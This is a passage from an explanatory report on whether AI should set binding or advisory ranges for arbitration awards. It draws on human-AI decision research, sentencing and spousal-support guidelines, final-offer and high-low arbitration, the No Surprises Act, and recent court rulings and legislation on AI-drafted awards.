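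Limiting people's choices can produce better results than either the person or the AI achieves alone. De Toni and colleagues simulated people who made the same pattern of mistakes as real participants in an earlier photograph study. At one level of distortion, the real people were right 77.1 percent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 85.7 percent of the time. The simulated people were right 91.9 percent of the time when they chose from the AI's lists. The AI removed answers that were almost certainly wrong, and the simulated people often picked the right one from the rest.

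The gain depends on the human having information the AI lacks. De Toni and colleagues assume that the human may have it, and acknowledge that otherwise combining the two may not be worthwhile. An arbitrator who reads the same file as the AI may still know from experience how floors fail, but her advantage over the AI is smaller than that of a doctor who has examined the patient.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a longer task in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. In their study, 1,600 people played a game in which a wildfire spread across a map of 100 squares. At each turn, the system greyed out the burning squares the AI rated too low, and the player chose one of the rest to put out. The researchers could vary the limit from 0, which in effect left only the AI's own choice, to 1, which left every burning square.

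Players did best under a tight limit, at around 0.1 on that scale. They did 29.65 percent better than people who played without help and 2.31 percent better than the AI playing alone, so most of the improvement came from the AI and a little from the human. Some of the 2.31 percent may be luck, because it is the result for the best of many settings, but people with the system also beat the AI at several other settings.

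For arbitration, this result supports both a narrow range and full automation. If the human adds about 2 percent to the AI's performance, that gain in accuracy alone would be a weak justification for a $1,350 fee. The fee might still be worth paying because parties also want a person who can explain the decision.

All of these experiments used separate options, such as "dog" or "bear", and each photograph had a single right answer. An award is an amount, so some mistakes are larger than others. If the right figure is $18,000, an award of $17,000 is a much smaller mistake than one of $9,500. Straitouri and colleagues leave continuous choices to future research. A provider could test them by giving arbitrators invented files with a known repair cost and randomly assigning them no range, an advisory one, a presumptive one or a binding one. Fifty files would be enough to show whether arbitrators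 go outside the range mainly when they should.

### When the options leave out the right answer

A limit that improves accuracy on average can still cause some people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. In the flooring dispute, it happens if the arbitrator would have correctly awarded $24,000 but the ceiling is $18,500.

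Every limit tested on answers from the photograph experiments caused some harm of this kind. There was also a trade-off between harm and accuracy, and the most accurate settings did not keep harm within 1 percent. If arbitration works the same way, a provider that chooses the most accurate range also accepts that some arbitrators will make errors they would not have made on their own.

Straitouri and colleagues show how to cap the harm with a formula much like the one for coverage. A system builder takes n cases that people decided without help and counts those in which the person was right but the AI's list would have left out their answer. If k is that count, the limit is loose enough when

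(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the highest acceptable rate of harm

With 199 cases, k can be at most 9 if the maximum is 5 percent, and at most 1 if it is 1 percent. The formula assumes that a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. No experiment can confirm this plausible assumption, because nobody can make the same decision afresh with both lists. Experiments can test a weaker assumption, that people are right at least as often with the shorter list, but it gives only lower and upper limits for the average harm, which are often far apart.

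The larger problem for arbitration is that a provider rarely knows which awards were right, and k counts only people who were right. If the provider treats every past award as correct, the harm is the share of awards that fall outside the range. A range with 90 percent coverage would then harm about 10 percent of cases, far more than the 1 or 5 percent in the photograph study. If some of those awards were mistakes, the true figure is lower, but the provider would need an audit to find out by how much.

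Even a perfect measure of accuracy could lead a provider to choose an unfair set. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, whose chances of being right are 40, 35 and 25 percent. The person choosing tends to confuse the most likely answer with the other two, but never confuses those two with each other. With all three answers available, the person is right 49 percent of the time. Removing the most likely answer raises accuracy to 60 percent, because the person then always picks correctly when one of the remaining two is right.

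Removing that answer is a clever way to label photographs but would be indefensible in arbitration. If the three answers were possible awards, every party who deserved the most likely one would have no chance of getting it, so that arbitrators would make fewer mistakes in other people's cases. An arbitration provider therefore can't just maximise accuracy. At a minimum, it should exclude an award only because the evidence makes it very unlikely, never because arbitrators find it confusing.

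### Learning from awards the range has shaped

A binding range also distorts the data the provider needs to check it, because every award has to fall inside the range. Measured coverage would be 100 percent even if half the arbitrators wanted to award an amount outside it. If the provider retrains its model on these awards, the errors can build up. Arbitrators who would have gone above $18,500 might settle at $17,000 or $18,000, so a new range based on their awards would have a lower ceiling, and the ceiling could drop again with the next retraining.

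A provider could avoid this by giving arbitrators no range in a random tenth of cases. This would add little work, because a human has to decide every case anyway. With 2,000 cases a year, it would produce about 200 unrestricted awards, enough to recalculate Q. The parties' kind of arbitration would depend on chance, so the provider would have to tell them about the lottery before they agreed to it.

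Alternatively, before seeing the range, every arbitrator could record the amount she would award. The provider could then measure coverage in all its cases instead of a tenth of them. But the record would also show how much the range cost a party. If the flooring arbitrator wrote down $24,000 and then had to award $18,500, the subcontractor would have a strong reason to ask for that record. The provider would therefore have a strong reason not to keep it.

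## What earlier limits on human awards have shown

Legislatures, official commissions and the parties themselves set limits on human deciders long before anyone proposed having an AI set them. The closest thing to a test of a binding range comes from the US federal courts, where for almost two decades judges could depart from sentencing ranges only on limited grounds. The ranges have been advisory since 2005.

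### When a binding range became advisory

Before the US introduced sentencing ranges, a sentence could depend heavily on the judge. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) cites a 1974 study in which one judge would have imposed three years and another twenty on the same defendant. In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines give a range of months for each case, based mainly on the offence and the defendant's criminal record. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, so it made them advisory. Further rulings in 2007 made it harder for appeal courts to overturn sentences outside the range.

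The binding ranges made judges' sentences somewhat more alike. According to a study of 25 cities that Yang reviews, the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 4.9 months (17 percent) just before the guidelines to 3.9 months (11 percent) in the first years under them. Variation grew again once judges could ignore the range. Many federal courthouses assign cases at random, so Yang could compare judges who had received similar cases. A defendant assigned to a judge one standard deviation harsher than average got an extra 2.6 months before Booker and an extra 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings.

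The two studies use different measures, but they can be roughly compared if judges' severity follows a bell curve. The expected gap between two randomly chosen judges is then 1.13 times the standard deviation. Yang's figures would therefore mean a gap of about 2.9 months before Booker and 6.0 months afterwards, compared with 4.9 months before the guidelines. Advisory ranges may have kept little of the consistency gained under the original guidelines, but the studies covered different courts and periods, so the comparison doesn't prove that judges are now less consistent than they were without guidelines.

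Judges' sentences also continued to diverge after the law had stopped changing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges within 30 cities and found that the average spread between the harshest and most lenient rose from 18.2 on its scale in the first years after Booker to 23.7 after the 2007 rulings and 27.6 by the end of 2017. Turnover may be part of the reason. In the published version of her study, Yang (2014) found that judges appointed after Booker seemed less anchored to the ranges than those who had once been bound by them. If the same happened in arbitration, a provider that made its binding range advisory might see little change at first and much more later.

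Federal judges now choose a sentence within the guideline range about half the time. The share was 61.3 percent in the first three years after *Booker*, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* shows it falling to 41.9 percent in 2022 and recovering to 51.5 percent in 2025. Without immigration cases, where judges usually stay within the range, the 2025 figure would be about 40 percent. The share was 11.8 percent in the Northern District of California and 76.4 percent in the Western District of Texas, although some of that gap must come from the kinds of cases each court hears.

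About 90 percent of the sentences outside the range in 2025 were below it. Prosecutors had asked for or agreed to more than half of these lower sentences, often because the defendant had helped them, so not all of them show a judge rejecting the guidelines. Still, a binding range would have hidden this pattern, because judges couldn't have sentenced outside it. If 90 percent of the arbitrators who left an AI's range went above it, the provider would have good reason to check whether its ceilings were too low.

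More consistent sentences aren't necessarily fairer. Going by the percentages from the 25 cities, the average sentence grew from about 29 months to about 35 as judges became more consistent. The guidelines may not have caused all of that increase, but a range can make judges consistent by making the lenient ones harsher. The evidence on racial gaps is mixed. Yang reports that the Commission found smaller demographic differences when the guidelines were binding, while other researchers found no significant change in sentence length after Booker. In a 2010 survey of judges, 75 percent said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the binding one.

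Limiting judges' discretion also leaves other people's discretion intact. Some offences carry a minimum sentence set by statute, and prosecutors decide whether to charge them. Yang found that prosecutors seemed to base that choice partly on which judge had the case. In arbitration, the parties have similar influence because they supply the facts the AI uses to compute its range. If larger claims produce higher ranges, the flooring subcontractor has a reason to ask for $35,000 instead of $24,000.

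A faulty calculation can skew the advice even when nobody manipulates it. The Commission later gave judges an online tool that shows the average and median sentences of similar defendants. *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, a critique by the law firm Carlton Fields, points out that these figures cover only people who went to prison. Suppose 40 of 100 similar defendants got probation and the other 60 got an average of 20 months in prison. The average is 12 months if probation counts as zero, but the tool would show 20. An AI range built only from cases in which the claimant won something would have the same fault.

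### Ranges for support after divorce

Canadian family courts use ranges to set spousal support. Before these existed, a Montreal lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *A Little Less Chaos* told clients that they might receive 40 percent of gross income in support on a good day and 15 percent on a bad one, depending on the judge. Two law professors, Carol Rogerson and Rollie Thompson, wrote formulas that give one range for the amount of support and another for how long it lasts. Justice Canada's *Spousal Support Advisory Guidelines* (2008) explains that the formulas built on patterns already emerging in the courts' decisions. An AI range would build on past awards in a similar way.

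A judge may order more or less than the formulas suggest, but this has become harder to do without explaining why. In 2019, according to LawNow, Alberta's Court of Appeal accepted that a judge's failure to explain an award outside the range could be grounds for an appeal court to review it. The court also encouraged lawyers to give judges the calculations and to think carefully about the numbers they enter. The range began as advice but has become presumptive, at least in Alberta, without any change in the legislation.

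No one seems to have published a national count of how often Canadian judges award spousal support outside the advisory range. There is better evidence of how they choose amounts within it. Justice Canada's *Spousal Support Advisory Guidelines*, a later guide for users, reports that one lawyer often asks for the top of the range, the other offers the bottom, and the court picks the middle with little analysis. The guide discourages this because the ranges are broad and choosing an amount within them is supposed to be the judge's real work.

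An arbitrator with a range of $9,500 to $18,500 could fall into the same habit and award $14,000, in effect leaving the amount to the AI. The Canadian formulas may encourage this because they produce a middle figure as well as a low and a high one, as Steps to Justice's *Spousal Support Advisory Guidelines* explains. An arbitration provider could leave out the middle figure. It could also easily find arbitrators who aren't really choosing by counting how many of their awards fall within a few hundred dollars of the middle.

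Arizona introduced a similar system in 2023. The judge first decides whether a spouse is eligible for support, then picks an amount from a range calculated under the Arizona Supreme Court's guidelines. The same order would suit AI-assisted arbitration, with the arbitrator deciding whether to award anything before the AI sets a range.

### Choosing one side's figure

Final-offer arbitration limits the arbitrator to two amounts set by the parties. Each party submits one figure, and the arbitrator must pick one of them unchanged. It is also called baseball arbitration because it is used in baseball players' salary disputes.

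Final-offer arbitration requires the arbitrator to choose one side's offer. The usual argument for it is that an arbitrator who can set any award tends to split the difference, so both sides make extreme demands. If she must choose one of the offers, an extreme demand is likely to lose. This argument exaggerates how easily extreme offers sway arbitrators who can set any award. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that the parties' offers do influence these arbitrators, but that they give more weight to the facts and less to the offers when the offers are far apart.

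The threat of losing brings the offers closer together, but usually not all the way. Suppose both companies in the flooring dispute expect the arbitrator's own figure to be around $15,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000, and expect her to choose whichever offer is nearer to it. The contractor offers $12,500 and the subcontractor asks for $17,500, so each has an even chance of winning. If the subcontractor asked for $1 more, it would receive the extra dollar about half the time, for an average gain of 50 cents. But its chance of winning would fall by about 0.01 percentage points, and losing means receiving $5,000 less, so the average loss would also be about 50 cents. The subcontractor therefore has no reason to change its offer, and the same reasoning applies to the contractor.

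Trainor, in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, gives the general result when the arbitrator's figure follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gap between the offers = σ × √(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

| Uncertainty about the arbitrator's figure (σ) | Contractor offers | Subcontractor asks |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $13,750 | $16,250 |
| $2,000 | $12,500 | $17,500 |
| $4,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The offers would meet only if both companies knew exactly what the arbitrator would decide. In this model, final-offer arbitration makes awards vary more. In the middle row, awards from an arbitrator free to choose any amount would have a standard deviation of $2,000, while awards that are always either $12,500 or $17,500 have a standard deviation of $2,500. A good AI forecast could narrow the gap between the offers by reducing the parties' uncertainty, without limiting the arbitrator any further.

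Both companies may prefer to settle rather than risk the wrong figure. Farber, in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, shows that greater uncertainty widens the range of settlements both would accept, but also makes the awards more extreme if they don't settle. He also shows that the party more afraid of risk makes the more reasonable offer, so it wins more often but gets less when it does. A small subcontractor that needs the money to pay its staff might ask for only $16,000, while a large contractor with many disputes can take more risk.

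### Medical bills and the median price

The No Surprises Act has tested final-offer arbitration on a very large scale. The US law protects patients from large bills when, for example, an emergency doctor has no contract with their insurer. If the doctor and the insurer can't agree on a price, each submits an offer and a private arbitrator picks one. The arbitrator must consider the insurer's median contracted rate for the same service in the area and other factors, such as the doctor's training and the difficulty of the case.

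In 2021 the government told arbitrators to presume that this median was the right price. A federal court in Texas struck down the presumption in early 2022, before the system for filing disputes had opened, so it was hardly ever tested. The government then issued milder rules that required arbitrators to look at the median first, disregard evidence it already reflected, and explain any reliance on other factors. The court rejected these too. In *Texas Medical Association v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (Jones, 2024), an appeals court upheld that decision because Congress had listed the factors without giving any of them extra weight, and the government had no authority to add any.

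The ruling was only that these agencies couldn't impose a presumptive figure, not that such a figure is a bad idea. As Jones describes it, an arbitrator who chose the offer nearest the median would have owed no explanation, while one who relied on anything else would have. Jones thought this unequal burden would bias results towards the median. She compared it to the sentencing guidelines, where starting from the range makes a sentence outside it less likely. Anyone who wants a presumptive AI range is counting on the same effect. A provider could reduce the bias by requiring reasons for every award, whether inside or outside the range.

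Without the presumption, the median has had little influence on awards. *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, published by CMS, the agency that runs the system, reports that the winning offer was above the median in about 87 percent of decisions in the second half of 2025. Doctors, hospitals and other care providers won 85 percent of the time. In 17 percent of decisions, one side won automatically because the other failed to submit an offer or pay its fees, but care providers also won 84 percent of the remaining cases.

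The government had expected about 22,000 disputes a year under the No Surprises Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025), there were 200,112 in 2022, 679,156 in 2023 and more than 1.46 million in 2024. Hoadley and Watts, in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, count 2.6 million in 2025 and 1.75 million in the first half of 2026.

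Jones noted that final-offer arbitration is supposed to make offers converge, but Hoadley and Watts see little sign of it. In 2025, the median award was 445 percent of the insurer's median rate when care providers won and 105 percent when insurers won. For a service with a median rate of $100, offers at those levels would be $445 and $105. An arbitrator who thought $300 was fair would have to award $445, the nearer offer. If the insurer had offered $200, she would have chosen that instead.

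Insurers don't seem to have learned to make that higher offer. In 2024 they offered the median rate or less in about 47 percent of disputes. They may fear that paying more in one case will raise the price in the next. According to CMS, care providers often base their offers on what insurers have paid before, so high awards can lead to higher demands. The most expensive tenth of awards started at 1,226 percent of the median rate in 2024 and at 1,771 percent in 2025.

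Arbitrators who must choose between two figures still reach very different results. In the last quarter of 2025, one arbitration company found for care providers in 99.4 percent of its cases, with a median award of 601 percent of the insurer's rate. Another found for them in 54.5 percent, with a median of 159 percent. Some of the gap may come from differences in the cases, because the side that files gets the first choice of arbitrator, whereas many federal judges are assigned cases at random. But arbitrators earn a fee for each eligible dispute, and the companies most favourable to care providers also received the most work.

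Hoadley and Watts estimate that the system cost $22.4 billion from 2022 to 2025. Of this, $15.6 billion is the amount by which awards exceeded the median rate, so the estimate depends on the median being a fair price, which is doubtful because insurers calculate it from their own contracts. In August 2026, the full appeals court held that the government's method was partly unlawful. ArentFox Schiff's *No More Surprise Medical Bills* explains that insurers had been allowed to count rates for services that the doctors concerned never performed, and to leave out bonus payments. The law firm filed briefs for the doctors' side, but the court agreed that both practices were wrong.

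If arbitrators had been bound by the median since 2022, they would have spent four years enforcing an unlawfully calculated figure. Their freedom to ignore it limited the damage but also let them approve some extraordinary prices. An AI range could go wrong in the same way if one side's records supplied most of the data. A general contractor with thousands of similar subcontracts could give the AI far more records of past payments than a flooring firm could.

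### Limits the parties choose

In a high-low agreement, the parties themselves set a floor and a ceiling before the decision. If the award is below the floor, the defendant pays the floor, and if it is above the ceiling, the defendant pays the ceiling. Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, explain that people who can't settle sign such agreements because each side is optimistic about winning but afraid of an extreme result.

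Suppose the flooring subcontractor thinks it has a 70 percent chance of getting $24,000 and a 30 percent chance of getting $6,000, for an average of $18,600. The contractor thinks the odds are the other way round, for an average of $11,400. Unless continuing the arbitration would cost them at least $7,200 between them, no settlement is acceptable to both. They could still agree on a floor of $12,000 and a ceiling of $18,000 for the award. By their own estimates, each gives up $2,400 on average. In return, each avoids its worst outcome, which is an award of $6,000 for the subcontractor and $24,000 for the contractor.

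Prescott and colleagues tested their theory on a national insurer's claims and found patterns consistent with it. High-low agreements limit extreme payments by design, so the data can't show that the limits produce more accurate awards. The parties don't have to choose limits that reflect what the case is worth. Gen Re, a reinsurance company, advises insurers to keep the ceiling within the policy limit so that the customer doesn't owe more than the insurance covers. It also suggests combining a high-low agreement with a one-day binding arbitration. The Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements* notes that most jurisdictions place some restrictions on these agreements in court cases.

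A high-low agreement is fair mainly because each side accepts a limit in exchange for the other side accepting one. A range set by an AI would lack this exchange, but a provider could restore it by having the AI only propose the limits. If the AI proposed $9,500 to $18,500, the subcontractor could weigh being guaranteed at least $9,500 against giving up anything above $18,500, and refuse if it was confident of winning in full.

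The parties could also keep the limits from the arbitrator. She would then decide the case on the evidence, without a range to influence her or a middle figure to choose by default. If she found no defects, she would award $24,000 and give her real reasons, and the contractor would pay $18,500 under the agreement. The provider could test its range against her unrestricted award. The subcontractor would see that the ceiling had cost it $5,500, but it would have known about and accepted the ceiling before she decided.

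## What the law lets an arbitrator hand to a machine

A high-low agreement works because the law lets two companies decide in advance how much power their arbitrator will have. It is less clear whether they can give that power to software. Some lawyers think the parties' consent is enough, since arbitration exists only by agreement. Others think an arbitrator must be a human who decides the case personally, even when using tools to help.

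Courts have rarely had to choose between these views. In the two best-known cases about AI and arbitration awards, one in Quebec and one in California, the losing side complained that the arbitrator had used AI without anyone's agreement. Someone who thinks consent is enough could object to that as strongly as someone who wants a human to decide.

### The case for consent

In *Don't Kill the Baby!*, Broyde and Mei (2024) argue that the Federal Arbitration Act already lets parties choose an AI arbitrator. The Supreme Court has held that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Courts already accept documents-only decisions, high-low limits and final-offer arbitration. In 1994, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that "parties can stipulate whatever procedures they want". He excepted trial by battle or ordeal and, "more doubtfully", by a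 panel of three monkeys.

That remark was a joke in a case about something else, so it doesn't settle much. If anything, its mention of monkeys suggests some doubt about non-human decision-makers.

Broyde and Mei also argue that a court would have little reason to set aside a machine's award, because an AI arbitrator can't commit misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence. This seems too optimistic, because if an AI overlooks the email in which the contractor approved the floor, the subcontractor is no better off than if a human arbitrator had refused to read it. A court might decide that overlooking evidence isn't the same as refusing to hear it, but then the subcontractor would have no remedy.

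The larger gap in the argument is that a court might enforce the two companies' agreement to use a machine and still doubt that the machine's output is an "award", which is what the Act requires courts to confirm. The Act doesn't explicitly require an arbitrator to be human, but it was written in 1925 and describes arbitrators as people who can be corrupt or partial and can summon witnesses. This supports Evans's view that American courts can't confirm a machine's decision.

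If Evans is right, the agreement could still be enforceable as a contract. The flooring companies could promise to pay whatever the machine decides, just as a buyer and a seller can promise to accept whatever price a valuer sets. If the contractor then refused to pay $15,000, the subcontractor could sue for breach of contract. The subcontractor would probably have a good case, but it would have to bring the kind of lawsuit that arbitration is supposed to avoid.

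### The duty to decide in person

Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person. At e-Court, the rule only put a person's name on the automated awards and didn't make that person read the files.

A separate rule forbids arbitrators to delegate their decisions. Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, cites an 1853 Virginia case in which the arbitrators had other people examine the accounts, then adopted those people's conclusions without looking at the supporting documents themselves. The court treated this as sufficient reason to set aside the award. An arbitrator who signs an AI's draft without looking at the supporting documents does much the same thing.

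Arbitrators have always had help from clerks who find cases and assistants who organise files. The rule against delegation therefore has to distinguish helping an arbitrator from replacing one, and until 2026 no court seems to have made that distinction for AI.

### The award with invented cases

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court of Quebec set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied on AI. A residential care provider, Centre de Santé Osman, said a Montreal health authority owed it about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for places it had kept available. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the notice came only in August 2024. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

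Osman and its trade association asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They argued that the 90-day deadline was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and forbids contracts to change that period. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment, even when the law concerns public policy. In any case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted that a contract can set a deadline for giving notice of a claim.

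The other ground was that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure. In his own analysis, he cited one scholarly article, three court decisions and one arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the court decisions and the award did not exist. The references he gave for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. He cited real cases only when summarising the parties' arguments.

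The health authority replied that the court needed expert evidence to conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court only has to find that something is more likely than not. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

Quebec's grounds for annulling an award don't mention AI, so Sheehan had to explain why delegating to it broke the agreed procedure. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because a judge may discover that a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion.

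A Quebec court can annul an award for a breach of procedure only if the breach is significant. The court must consider how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Sheehan found that the invented cases were central to the reasoning and that a proper check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

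He also made clear that AI use doesn't automatically invalidate an award. The result might differ if an arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a less important issue. Research assistants, clerks and translation help remain acceptable as long as the arbitrator stays responsible for the drafting. The law firm BLG, in *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, reads this as allowing assistance but prohibiting delegation.

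The invented cases are strong evidence that nobody checked the award, but weaker evidence that a machine decided it. The arbitrator may have concluded for himself that a notice almost three years after the refusal was too late, then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. Real authority was available, since the Court of Appeal had enforced a 120-day notice clause in 2012 despite the same public-policy objection. But the court heard that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, so real research could have changed the result.

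The ruling also depends on invented citations, a mistake that newer models make less often, as Posner and Saran found with GPT-5. An arbitrator who gave a good model the whole file and signed its award without reading it would delegate far more than one who only asked for citations. But if every citation were real, the losing party would have no evidence of the delegation to show the court.

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. It says the ruling could matter abroad because the ground Sheehan used closely matches one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce each other's arbitration awards. Under that ground, a court may refuse to enforce a foreign award if the arbitrator didn't follow the procedure the parties agreed on, though most courts also require the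 defect to be serious or to have affected the result.

This ground should help parties who openly choose AI, because the machine is then part of the agreed procedure. But the Convention also lets a court refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy. A court in a country that considers human judgment essential could refuse to enforce a machine's award even if both companies had agreed to let the machine decide.

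### An American challenge that failed early

John LaPaglia, who bought games on Valve's online store Steam, claimed that Valve's monopoly had cost him an estimated $3,266.72 in higher prices. An American Arbitration Association (AAA) arbitrator heard his claim along with 22 other customers' claims and ruled for Valve in January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court to vacate the award. His lawyer argued, among other things, that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

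Most of the evidence was circumstantial. According to Morrow's petition, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year, although the hearing had produced a 2,000-page transcript. He had told the parties that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos and had used ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club. The award also contained statements with no source in the record, such as one about horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox. LaPaglia's side asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph and got the answer that AI had probably written it.

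The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the claim "iffy", partly because it relied on ChatGPT's opinion. That scepticism seems right, since chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI-written text and a person can write 29 pages in 15 days. The unsourced statements are better evidence, but a human arbitrator can also bring in facts from outside the record. According to the petition, the Roblox statement was untrue, but Roblox does host horror games made by its users.

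In December, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) for lack of jurisdiction, without weighing any of this. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts the power to hear a challenge to an award. They can hear one if the parties come from different states, as LaPaglia and Valve did, but only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The arbitrator had awarded nothing, and the court held that it couldn't count what LaPaglia might win in a new arbitration. Valve said that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

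In *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Reynolds noted while the case was pending that no American court had decided whether AI authorship alone justifies vacating an award. The dismissal left that question open and suggests that state courts will usually decide it for small claims. An award of $15,000 in the flooring dispute would fall far below the $75,000 limit, so a challenge would normally go to a state court. State law on AI in arbitration could therefore affect more of these cases than any federal ruling.

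### California's new law

California's governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) has no urgency clause or starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for bills signed this year.

The new section 1282.1 of California's Code of Civil Procedure has two main rules. An arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool, and may not rely on information that generative AI produces from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Generative AI means a system that can produce synthetic content, such as text or images, that resembles its training data.

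An earlier version was longer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) sets out the draft as it stood in June:

| Rule for arbitrators | June draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Don't delegate any part of the decision-making process to generative AI | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose AI information from outside the record before relying on it | Yes | Yes |
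| Don't let AI replace independent analysis of the facts, law and evidence | Yes | No |
| Don't give AI tasks that could influence procedural or substantive decisions | Yes | No |
| Don't assume that sources exist if the AI can't cite them in a checkable way | Yes | No |
| Take responsibility for every aspect of the award | Yes | No |

The committee's analysis describes the draft's bans as mostly synonyms for "delegate", which would mean that removing some of them changed little. But the ban on tasks that could influence a decision was much broader than the rest. Even sorting the flooring invoices by date could influence an award, because it affects what the arbitrator notices. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the earlier text would make the AAA's AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable".

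A court could read the deletions as a sign that the legislature wanted arbitrators to use AI for everything short of deciding, or as an edit to remove repetition. The section doesn't define "delegate" or set a penalty, so someone will probably have to challenge an award to settle which reading is right.

The AAA opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. It told the committee that safeguards like those in the bill might "inadvertently impede innovation", and pointed to the AI standards it published in 2025, which cover areas including accuracy, transparency and accountability. The AAA had a commercial interest, since it sells an AI-led service. Its position was also a little awkward, because the deleted rule on independent analysis closely resembled its own guidance to arbitrators.

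### Drafts, ranges and statistical models in California

The AI Arbitrator is probably lawful in California if "delegate" means handing over the final say, because the human arbitrator can change any figure or sentence before signing. But "delegate" can also mean handing over the work, and in that sense an AI that determines whether the contractor gave proper notice has done part of the deciding, even if the arbitrator later agrees. The words "any part" support this stricter reading, as does the AAA's own description of the AI's output as a "preliminary decision".

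An arbitrator would be on safer legal ground if she recorded her own decision before opening the AI's draft, because the AI would then be checking a decision she had already made. Doing this could also reduce anchoring.

The disclosure rule creates another difficulty, because the AI may use information outside the record. It might recommend deducting $9,000 because the repair bill matches the photographs, which are in the record. But if it recommends that amount because arbitrators usually accept such bills, it is using old awards that neither company submitted, and the arbitrator would have to tell the companies before relying on that information. She can't assume they already know, because they don't see the AI's analysis of the issues.

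The law may not cover a binding range at all. A quantile regression model that turns past awards into a range of $9,500 to $18,500 produces two numbers, not text or images, so it probably isn't generative AI. The arbitrator also may not be delegating anything. If the companies agreed that she could award only an amount in that range, they never gave her the power to award $24,000. Even if a language model set the range, she could argue that the companies had limited her power themselves.

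California could therefore restrict a draft that the arbitrator is free to rewrite but not a range that she must stay within. The disclosure rule has the same gap because it covers only information from generative AI. Under section 1282.1, an arbitrator would have to disclose a chatbot's statement about usual repair costs but not a statistical model's estimate of them.

Drawing the line at generative AI could have strange results. In Arbitrus, the definition of generative AI covers the language model that writes the reasons, but probably not the classifiers that first choose the winner. A better law would regulate a system by how much of the decision it controls, whatever kind of software it uses.

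### Whether California can enforce the ban

The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements for worse treatment. Broyde and Mei cite *Perry v. Thomas*, in which the Supreme Court held that the Act overrode a California law on wage disputes, and *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, in which it enforced a ban on class actions that California's courts would have struck down. They wrote before California's SB 574, but their argument easily applies to it. If two companies agree to an AI-drafted award and California forbids the arbitrator to produce one, the state is denying them the procedure they chose.

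The law bans arbitrators from delegating to generative AI, but for judges it only tells California's Judicial Council to revisit an existing standard. A company that wanted to overturn the ban could cite this difference as evidence that the state had singled out arbitration.

California can reasonably answer that SB 574 regulates how arbitrators do their job, as the state's rules on disclosing conflicts of interest already do, and doesn't invalidate any arbitration agreement or send any dispute to court. In *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), the Supreme Court let California apply one of its own arbitration procedures where the contract had chosen California law.

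Whether federal law overrides the ban may depend on the contract. If the flooring subcontract names the AI Arbitrator, the ban interferes with the companies' express choice, and the case for overriding it is strong. If the subcontract says only that "an arbitrator" will decide, the companies probably expected a person. In that case the ban protects their agreement, and federal law has little to override.

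Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) reported in January that a Senate analysis had found few difficulties with the rules for lawyers but raised questions about those for arbitrators. Section 1282.1 isn't yet in force, so no court has ruled on it.

### European rules and institutional guidelines

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. The Act allows these systems but requires their makers and users to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, among other duties. These requirements are due to apply from December 2027.

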